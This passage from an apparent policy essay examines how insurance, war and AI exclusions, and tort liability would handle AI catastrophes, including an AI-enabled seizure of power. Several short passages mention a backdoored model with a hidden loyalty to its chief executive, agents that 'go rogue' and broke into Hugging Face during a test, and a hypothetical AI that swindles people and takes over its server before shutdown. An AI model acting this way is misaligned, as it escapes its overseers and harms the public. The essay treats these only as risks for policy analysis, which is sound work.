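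Strict liability of this kind could help when an AI system run by one state damages another, because the victims would not need access to the model or its logs. The convention is poorly suited to a seizure of power, however. Governments bring the claims, so victims depend on a government being willing to take up their case. The convention also excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals, who would be the main victims if a ruler turned AI against the public.

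### Paying for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

The UN Compensation Commission, the largest completed scheme for making a state pay, followed a military defeat. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the losses its invasion had caused and created the commission to handle the claims. Iraq had to accept these terms as part of the ceasefire.

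The commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion. It could not hold a trial for each, so it used standard payments and statistical sampling for many of the smaller ones. A person who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed sum, usually $2,500, with simple proof of having left. The commission gave individuals priority over companies and governments. It awarded about $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants.

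The money came from Iraq's oil. Under sanctions, Iraq could export oil legally only through arrangements that the UN controlled, so the UN could take a share of the revenue, at first 30 per cent, later 25 per cent and then 5 per cent or less. Iraqis who had no say in the war paid much of the compensation, which Iraq finished paying in January 2022, more than thirty years after the invasion and almost two decades after Saddam Hussein, who had ordered it, lost power.

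Iraqi citizens could claim only if they also held another nationality. The commission compensated people harmed by Saddam Hussein's invasion, but it had no mandate to compensate the many Iraqis he had imprisoned or tortured at home.

### The claims bodies for Ukraine

Ukraine's supporters have borrowed parts of this design, although Russia has not been defeated. They could not use the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, so in 2023 they set up a Register of Damage through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The register began taking claims in April 2024, starting with those for damaged homes, and had received more than 80,000 by the end of 2025. It records claims and evidence but cannot decide how much anyone should receive.

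That task would fall to an International Claims Commission. In December 2025, more than thirty countries and the European Union signed a convention in The Hague to create it. The convention allows the commission to begin only after 25 ratifications and once it has enough money for its early work. The convention does not itself provide a fund to pay the awards.

The obvious source of money is Russia's central bank reserves, of which about €210 billion is frozen in the European Union. Ukraine's reconstruction is likely to cost more than twice as much. European leaders agreed in December 2025 to keep the reserves frozen, but they could not agree to use them to back a loan to Ukraine, so they borrowed €90 billion instead. Belgium, where most of the reserves are held, feared that Russia would sue and that Belgium would have to cover the cost. Freezing a state's money keeps it available, but giving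 it to victims without that state's consent raises the question of immunity again.

If a regime seized power with AI, foreign governments could freeze the reserves it held abroad. This would give them leverage if the reserves were large enough and they were willing to risk retaliation. The regime's citizens might still have no claim to the money. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, for example, covers only damage inside Ukraine, so Russians jailed by their own government for opposing the war cannot apply.

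## Correlated losses and exclusions for war, state attacks and AI

Someone who cannot make a hostile government pay may still be able to claim on insurance, but only if the policy covers the loss and the insurer has enough money. Both become doubtful when one event harms many policyholders at once. Insurers have long excluded war for this reason, and many are now adding exclusions for AI.

### Why pooling stops working

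Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 billion loss. Its claims will average $1 billion a year. If the losses are independent, total claims will exceed $5 billion in only about one year in 1,900.

If the 100 losses always happen together, like the break-ins from a shared flaw described earlier, the expected cost is the same but the insurer owes $100 billion in one year out of 100. To be as safe as before, it needs twenty times as much capital, the money it keeps for bad years.

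Investors want a return for putting their capital at risk. If they want 8 per cent a year, $5 billion of capital adds $4 million to each premium, while $100 billion adds $80 million. The average loss per policy is $10 million in both cases, so the premium before expenses rises from $14 million to $90 million, or nine times the expected loss, which few buyers would pay.

Most real losses are neither fully independent nor certain to happen together. Statisticians measure the link between two losses with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If every pair of losses has the same correlation, the variance of the total (a measure of how widely it spreads around its average) is

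nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of policies and σ² is the variance of a single loss. The n losses contribute σ² each. Every loss also tends to move with the n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1)ρσ².

In the example, σ is about $99.5 million. The table shows the typical variation (the standard deviation) in the insurer's average cost per policy.

| Correlation | 100 policies | 10,000 policies |
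|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 0.1 | $32.9 million | $31.5 million |
| 1 | $99.5 million | $99.5 million |

With a correlation of only 0.1, selling a hundred times as many policies hardly makes the average cost any steadier.

A correlation of 0.1 can also come from a rare event that hits all 100 policyholders at once. The correlation would be roughly 0.1 if such an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and the rest of the policyholders' risk were independent. Ten years of claims would almost certainly not include one, but the insurer would need the full $100 billion to be able to pay in more than 99.9 per cent of years.

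Insurers would therefore have trouble estimating the correlation from past claims even with good records, which they often lack. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most organisations hit by cyber attacks had no duty to report them and kept quiet to protect their reputations, so early cyber insurers had to guess how often attacks happened and what they cost.

The size of each loss may be just as uncertain. Some losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance a year of a loss above $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then add about $23 million to the expected annual cost, as do losses between $10 billion and $100 billion and every tenfold range above that. No premium would be high enough for unlimited cover, so the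 insurer has to set a limit.

### Dependence on a few models

Thousands of otherwise unrelated companies now use the same few AI models. CSIS lists hiring, lending, healthcare and legal research among the uses. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no attacker and no AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

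Misuse could spread in the same way. If an insider planted a hidden loyalty in a popular model, every hospital, bank and ministry using the model would have it, though the model might keep working normally for most of them. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can cause harm even when it functions exactly as its designers intended. A model that followed secret orders from its developer's chief executive would be an extreme case, and an insurer watching for breakdowns might miss it.

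Spreading policyholders across several models reduces the money an insurer needs, provided the models fail independently. Suppose the 100 policyholders in the example depend equally on four models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. Two or more would fail together in only about one year in 1,700, so the insurer would need $25 billion rather than $100 billion. But four products built on the same underlying model, or running in the same cloud, could all fail at once.

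A company can also protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but Leung and colleagues warn that this reduces the risk only if the second supplier can take over the work.

### One government over every policyholder

A seizure of power would cause correlated losses even among firms that used no AI. A new regime could freeze every bank account, close the courts and shut down the internet at once. It could also take control of all four AI suppliers in the example, and the insurer would then need $100 billion again.

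Insurers usually prepare for local disasters by spreading their risk across customers in different places. That would help if a seizure of power affected one small country and the insurer did most of its business elsewhere. It would help much less in the United States, which buys more insurance than any other country, and less still if the new ruler went on to dominate other countries, as Forethought fears.

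The insurer's investments could also lose value as the claims arrived. Suppose it holds $5 billion, with 60 per cent in shares and bonds from the affected country. If those fall by 40 per cent, it loses $1.2 billion before paying any claims. A foreign reinsurer might be able to cover the shortfall, but exchange controls or sanctions could stop the money from reaching policyholders.

Insurers can see how much business they have in each country, so they can limit their exposure to a political disaster, but they often don't know which AI models their customers use.

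### What AI insurance covers at present

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of the market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently judged each combination from public material, such as product pages, regulatory filings and press reports, using language models to help find and check evidence.

In 68 per cent of the combinations, insurers had taken no visible position or the product had nothing to do with the threat. The other 461 combinations fell into three groups:

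| Position | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 52.7% | The insurer publicly offers cover for this threat |
| Silent | 27.5% | The policy neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it |
| Excluded | 19.7% | The insurer has stated that it will not pay |

The affirmative share is a generous estimate because it counts a threat as covered if an insurer's advertising named it. The cover on sale may also poorly match the problems that occur. A follow-up study by most of the same team examined 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

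None of the 55 threats is a leader using AI to take or abuse power. The closest to a shared political loss is the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many other products depend on. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covered the combined losses from such a failure across many insurers' customers.

They argue that a faulty model differs from a hurricane, which starts outside the companies involved and has a wind speed that insurers can measure. A faulty model has no obvious scale of severity. Its failure counts as random under a shortened version of Berliner's criteria, and the customers have no control over it. But the losses arrive together and have no clear upper limit, and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay.

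Deliberate misuse by the model's developer would be even harder to insure, because a plotter would probably act when the most organisations depended on the model.

Leung and colleagues compare foundation-model failure with the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update. An earlier attack, also spread through a software update, caused much larger losses and a long dispute over who should pay.

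### NotPetya and Merck's war exclusion

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. A former White House official put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Merck, an American drug company, used the accounting program in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Its property insurance covered damage to computer data and software, up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

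The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its military or its agents. They argued that an attack by Russia's military on Ukraine was hostile in the ordinary sense of the word. Merck replied that the exclusion was about war and that the company had nothing to do with the conflict.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, so it did not apply to an attack that came through commercial accounting software and damaged a drug company, even if a government was behind it. The judges stressed that insurers had used similar wording for many years and could have changed it as cyber attacks became common.

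Some insurers had already settled by that stage, leaving nearly $700 million in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a NotPetya claim of more than $100 million with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022. Because of these settlements, no American state's highest court ruled on whether the old war exclusion applied to NotPetya.

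### How the newer clauses decide who attacked

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where many specialist insurers do business, responded in August 2022 by requiring clearer exclusions in standalone cyber policies. Policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. They also had to state whether they covered computers outside the affected country and how the insurer and policyholder would decide which state was responsible for an attack.

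The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published four model clauses in 2021. The strictest excludes all state cyber operations. The others exclude only the most serious operations, and one of them still covers computers outside the country that suffers the main damage. Under that clause, a company in Merck's position could probably claim for its American computers, even if an insurer proved that NotPetya had crippled Ukraine.

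The 2021 clauses treated the view of the government where the damaged computers were located as the main evidence of who was responsible. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference and withhold payment. If the government took too long or reached no conclusion, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence. Policyholders disliked having to wait for governments, which can be slow. Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack.

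The association revised the clauses in January 2023. Under one set, the insurer and the customer now consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement by the government. The other set leaves out this procedure. Under both, the insurer must still prove that the exclusion applies.

These clauses rely on the local government being fairly honest about who carried out an attack, but after a seizure of power, that government might be the attacker. A new regime that had used AI to disable the country's networks could blame a foreign enemy, and an insurer might then cite that accusation to avoid paying the victims. The 2023 wording is safer because it allows a court to weigh other evidence.

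Coverage may also depend on when the plotters became the government. A chief executive who attacks a country's networks to take power is not yet a state, so an exclusion for state-backed attacks might not apply. But traditional war exclusions often also name civil war, revolution and "military or usurped power". In a 1974 case about a hijacked Pan Am airliner, a federal appeals court held that usurped power meant at least a de facto government. By that test, a policy might cover losses from a plot only if the plot failed.

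The newer clauses define war as armed conflict involving physical force, and list the usurpation of power as one form of it. A takeover without physical force might therefore fall outside the war exclusion, although the exclusion for state-backed attacks could still apply to the new regime's later actions. No court is known to have considered how these exclusions apply to an AI-enabled seizure of power.

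### The aircraft that Russia kept

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were leasing more than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, from foreign owners. Western sanctions required the owners to end the leases. On 10 March the Russian government restricted exports of aircraft, and most of the leased aircraft stayed in Russia.

An insurer that covers hundreds of aircraft normally expects to lose them one at a time, in crashes, but here one government's order trapped them all. The owners' policies had separate sections for "all risks", which covered accidents and other ordinary losses, and "war risks", which included seizure or detention by a government. The war section often had a much lower limit, so the cause of the loss determined both which insurers had to pay and how much the owners could recover.

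In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher ruled in the High Court in London on claims by six groups of owners for 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines. He decided that the owners had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, because by then it was more likely than not that they would never get them back. The cause was the Russian government's order, not simply the airlines' refusal to return the aircraft, so the war-risk insurers had to pay and the all-risks insurers did not.

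AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, originally claimed about $3.5 billion under its all-risks cover. Its war cover had a limit of $1.2 billion, and the court awarded it about $1.035 billion. By then, AerCap had recovered part of its losses through separate settlements over some of the aircraft. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind the Court of Appeal.

The owners won more than three years after losing the aircraft. They could bring the case because they had insured in London, beyond Russia's reach. A company with a data centre under a hostile regime would have the same advantage if its policy named a foreign court. But its insurers might also have set a low limit on this kind of loss, as AerCap's had. Because of that limit, AerCap's insurers did not have to pay in full for every aircraft that the order trapped.

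### Exclusions for AI

Unlike war exclusions, which depend on who caused a loss, the new AI exclusions depend on whether AI was involved. They can therefore apply to an employee's careless use of AI as well as to a dictator's misuse of it.

Three come from ISO, a company whose standard policy wording many American insurers use. They took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains what each removes from a business's general liability cover:

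| Endorsement | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a firm's products and completed work |

The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion. According to CSIS, it removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer might therefore lose cover because the person suing it alleged, perhaps wrongly, that AI was involved.

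More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions once approved. AIG, for example, has permission but no current plans to use it. In July a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how common the exclusions were until businesses renewed their policies. By September, ISO's generative AI exclusion was already on thousands of general liability policies, according to Rosanes (2026).

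The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight main types of standard business insurance, using an analysis adapted from Aon's. Cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and unavailable for 90. The map by Leung and colleagues shows much more cover, partly because it includes specialist AI products, which have small limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

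Insurers and their customers will probably argue about the phrase "arising out of". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers help customers buy cover and so have an interest in making it wider, but the uncertainty is real. If a police officer arrests the wrong person after a chatbot summarises the evidence badly, the injury arises partly from the summary and partly from the officer's decision.

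AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are also putting cyber insurers' definitions of a hack in doubt, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or a contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. ISO has confirmed that it is also drafting exclusions for agents.

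These changes would mostly hurt the suppliers of AI and the people with claims against them. A liability exclusion does not affect the property insurance of a newspaper whose presses a regime destroys. But if the newspaper sued the company that sold the regime its AI, that company might have no insurance to pay the claim. The ISO exclusion applies only to generative AI, so it might not apply to a camera system that only recognises faces, though Berkley's exclusion probably would.

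### How much the industry could pay

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its share prospectus of 26 October 2026 that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The industry might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic added that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

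Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is easy to find plausible losses that would exceed what insurers could pay.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| More than $10 billion | Estimated worldwide damage from NotPetya |
| $20–30 billion | Insurable value of one very large data centre site |
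| About $715 billion | Capital of the world's reinsurers at the end of 2024, by Aon's estimate |
| $1.5 trillion | A 5 per cent fall in a year's output of the American economy |
| $3.5 trillion | Worldwide cost over five years of an attack on a major payments system, in a 2023 scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers |

The data centre figure comes from S&P Global, which expects insurers to struggle to cover such sites fully even against ordinary risks. Reinsurers could not use all of their $715 billion to pay for AI losses, because the same money backs their cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else. Other insurers also have capital, including roughly $1 trillion held by American property and casualty companies, but that money backs their existing customers' policies.

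However, insurers could survive an event that ruined many of their customers, because they would owe far less than the whole economic loss. Many people and businesses would have no relevant policy, and deductibles, waiting periods and exclusions would reduce or rule out payments to others. After the CrowdStrike failure, the insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies had lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent.

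A large AI developer may have more money than its insurers would put at risk. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so victims could not count on the cash still being there.

Insurers can sell some cover for correlated losses if they keep the limits low. With a $50 million limit on each of the 100 policies in the first example, an insurer would owe at most $5 billion, even if every customer claimed on the same day. But each customer would recover only 5 per cent of its $1 billion loss.

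## Liability rules when the worst case could never reach a court

When insurance covers only a small part of a loss, the victims can try to recover the rest by suing whoever caused it. The prospect of lawsuits should also make AI developers more careful. But this incentive is weakest for the largest losses, which no company could pay for, and it may disappear if the people responsible end up running the country.

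### When the loss is larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion loss, and spending $1 billion on security would halve that chance. The spending would save society $2.5 billion on average. But the developer cannot lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the spending would save it only $250 million on average, and it would not spend the money. It would have to be worth more than $200 billion for the security to save it more than it cost.

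This is the judgment-proof problem, and it can affect richer companies too. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that an AI system might help spread a more destructive virus. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for only about 6 per cent of a $16 trillion loss.

### When the wrongdoer controls the courts

In the example, a bankrupt developer would at least pay its victims ten cents for each dollar they lost. After a successful seizure of power, victims might get nothing, because a chief executive who had used the company's AI to take over the state could replace the judges or cancel every claim against the company.

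Only failed plots would then lead to damages. That still gives a board a reason to stop a plot early. But once a plot is under way, the threat of ruinous lawsuits gives the plotters another reason to finish it, since they won't face those lawsuits if they win.

Victims might be able to sue abroad. A private company does not normally have sovereign immunity, so a foreign court could order it to pay and could seize its local offices and bank balances. But the court would usually need some connection with the case, which people harmed at home by their own rulers might struggle to show. The regime could also nationalise the developer and claim sovereign immunity for it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *The limits of liability* (2024), points out that a judgment is hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. Weil suggests treaties under which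 countries would enforce each other's judgments, but a regime that had abolished lawsuits at home would be unlikely to honour one.

A foreign liability insurer might not pay either, because it normally waits for a judgment or settlement that establishes what its customer owes. A newspaper with its own property insurance from a foreign insurer would have a better chance of being paid, since it would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the regime fell, a new government could reopen the courts to old claims, but by then the developer might have no money.

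### Charging for what nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes extra punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms that could have become catastrophes. Developers would then pay before the worst happens, while the courts still function and the developers can still pay.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the hundred patients, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

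The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive damages for one victim, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much the precautions that would have protected this victim would also reduce the catastrophic risk. For precautions that halve the victim's expected harm, EP is 1 if they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

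The size of the award depends heavily on what CT means. Suppose a model has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which makes N $1 billion. It also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss that the developer could pay for. If the developer owed $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller loss occurred, its expected punitive payment would be only $10 million, or 1 per cent of $1 billion. To raise that expected payment to $1 billion, a court would have to award $100 billion.

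The formula produces an award of $100 billion if CT is the compensable harm expected in advance, $10 million. Weil defines CT that way but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which would produce an award of only $1 billion. The larger award fits Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay for roughly as much harm as they expect to cause. The $2 billion award in the drug trial would achieve this only if a failure of that kind was almost certain.

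The table shows the award needed when N is $1 billion.

| Chance of a compensable case | Punitive damages needed in that case |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

A jury would have to estimate N with help from each side's experts. Weil suggests testing whether a model can cause each kind of catastrophe, and then how likely it would be to do so. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argued that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. Pricing the harm might be just as difficult. In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out what life was worth to the person who died, and the loss of self-government has no accepted price.

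American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have never based them on a catastrophe that did not happen, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. Weil expects legislatures to be more willing than courts to make these changes, but concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that lawsuits can make catastrophic risks worse under some conditions, and that the law should sometimes remove liabilities.

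### Why the scheme needs compulsory insurance

A $100 billion award would deter a developer worth $50 billion no more than a $50 billion award would, since either would ruin it. With a 1% chance of the award, the developer would expect to lose about $500 million, half of what Weil intends. Full insurance would cost more than $1 billion, so the developer would rather go uninsured.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The requirement for training would be based on the abilities the developer expects the model to have, and the requirement for deployment on the abilities found in testing. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to self-insure could not train or deploy the model. Even executives who thought a catastrophe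 impossible, and so did not expect a lawsuit, would have to pay for the risk up front. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) similarly suggests that regulators could make catastrophe cover a condition of a developer's licence.

The insurance market may be too small for this. Weil understood in 2024 that policies tended to cover no more than about $10 billion. At that limit, the developer and its insurer could together pay $60 billion of the $100 billion award. An insurer could cover the whole award only if the chance of a compensable case were at least 10 per cent.

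Bans on insuring punitive damages are a further obstacle. In California, New York, Florida and Illinois, an insurer could pay the $1 billion of compensation in the example but generally none of the $100 billion in punitive damages. Its expected cost would be $10 million, while the expected harm is just over $1 billion. The premium would therefore reflect only about 1 per cent of the expected harm, and the insurer would have little reason to care about the rest.

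Bans on insuring punitive damages are usually justified on the ground that wrongdoers should feel their punishment. That reason is weaker for the punitive damages Weil proposes, because they are meant to put a price on risk, and an insurer would pass that price on through the premium. A legislature could exempt them from the bans. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that limiting or abolishing punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether society would benefit.

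Even compulsory insurance might not pay for a chief executive's plot, because a rule bars insurers from covering wilful acts. A law could require the insurer to pay the victims anyway and then pursue the wrongdoer. Britain's compulsory motor insurance offers a partial precedent. In 1964 an English court let a man claim from the insurance industry's fund after a driver deliberately injured him, although the driver could not have claimed on a policy.

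### Whether a plot leaves small failures behind

Weil designed the scheme mainly for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In one of Weil's examples of a near miss, an AI swindles people online to gather resources and takes over its own server before someone shuts it down. A human plot might go wrong in similar ways. An engineer testing a backdoor might expose a hospital's records, or a chief executive's allies might use an unreleased model to hack a journalist.

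The hospital and the journalist could sue because a court can measure their losses. Citizens whose government the plotters hoped to overthrow probably could not, since they would not yet have lost anything. Weil also accepts that liability law cannot deal with election interference. And if an auditor found the backdoor before it hurt anyone, a court would have no compensation to add punitive damages to, however close the plot had come to success.

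Victims who could prove a plot would have little trouble proving malice, so punitive damages would be easier to win against the plotter than in an ordinary AI accident. The company might still escape them if the court did not attribute the plotter's intent to it. Estimating N would be harder, because testing whether a model would help with a coup does not show how likely its owner is to ask.

The most serious difficulty is that a careful plotter tries to avoid small failures. One reader asked Weil what would happen if an offender gained control before the courts could rule. Weil replied that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few warning shots, and that it was unclear whether any politically viable policy would reduce such risks much.

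Weil argues that the scheme can work without any near misses, as long as developers expect them. But a plotter who hides the plot better makes near misses less likely and also improves the plot's chance of success. Honest companies might also learn to prevent small failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil included EP in the formula partly to address this, by giving the largest awards to victims whose protection would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

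The scheme, like a large deductible, would probably affect the plotter's colleagues more than the plotter, even if none of those colleagues had ever thought about a coup.

### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. Weil explains that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer had checked its access logs, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the victim may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

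A victim could instead claim that the model was a defective product. The court would then usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is a very similar question. This kind of claim also requires a commercial seller, so it would not cover a chief executive who used an unreleased model inside the company. Forethought considers this one of the most dangerous routes to power.

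Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks courts could extend the rule to AI but are unlikely to do so now.

Deliberate misuse also raises the question of whether a company should pay for a harm that someone else chose to cause. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had blown up a store of explosives, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable for the damage. A developer whose model a foreign state stole might be in a similar position. But American courts have generally refused to hold gun makers strictly liable for their customers' crimes, and a developer would argue that its model is more like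 a gun than a store of explosives, because it is safe until somebody misuses it.

Weil favours strict liability because it rewards developers for discovering new precautions, while a negligence rule rewards them only for adopting established ones. Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation, but Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceeded their benefits. Strict liability might also suit insurers, who could focus on how dangerous a model is instead of guessing what a court would call reasonable. Trout concludes that insurers would reduce harm most effectively if the law made a single party liable without proof of fault.

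However, a negligence rule can work better when a company is judgment-proof. Suppose the security in the first example cost $400 million instead of $1 billion. Under strict liability, it would still save the $50 billion developer only $250 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under a negligence rule that required this security, a developer that bought it would owe nothing after an accident. It would save the whole $500 million it otherwise expected to pay, so it would buy the security. This works only if the court knows which precautions to demand and can tell whether the developer took them.

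Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability could make insuring against injury so much more expensive that the people it protects end up worse off, unless it also makes them much safer. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, since people can buy very little insurance of their own against a catastrophe.

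### When a state misuses a company's model

If a ministry used a licensed model to track its critics, sovereign immunity might prevent the critics from suing. Even where they could sue, Weil doubts that damages would change officials' behaviour, because officials respond more to politics than to costs that the public pays.

The victims might then sue the developer. Some American states let a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, so the developer could have to pay for the ministry's share of the harm. But the victims would first have to show that the developer was liable, and that it could have foreseen this kind of abuse. If the customer was the American government, the developer might have another defence. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, contractors have often been able to avoid liability for designs that the government specified.

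The Israeli company NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments, has already lost a case of this kind. In 2019 attackers used its software to target about 1,400 people through WhatsApp, and WhatsApp sued NSO. NSO argued that it shared its government customers' immunity, but an American appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages.

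The judge then cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation, so a court would probably uphold it only if the law changed. The damages against NSO were awarded to WhatsApp, not to the journalists and activists whose phones the software had targeted. A developer that only licensed a model would have a stronger defence than NSO, whose own software sent the attacks through WhatsApp's servers.

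If a government nationalised its AI developers, victims could lose the ability to sue even those developers. Weil thinks restraining governments will probably require other measures, such as AI systems designed to follow the law whoever gives the orders.

### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

In February 2026 Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill that would have protected developers from many of these claims. Under the bill, which OpenAI supported, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). To qualify, the developer would also have to meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. BillTrack50 explains that a developer could meet them by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement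 with a federal agency.

The bill would have protected a developer whose carelessness let a thief or a foreign ministry misuse its model, but not a company that a court held responsible for its chief executive's plot. A shield like this would also undermine compulsory insurance, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly warned California's advisers that insurance probably would not work without liability.

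Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, made them liable if their models seriously harmed children, and set up a system for reporting incidents. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In May the legislature passed SB 315, and the governor signed it on 6 July. It requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports. The audits could give insurers some of the evidence they lack but do not provide money for victims.

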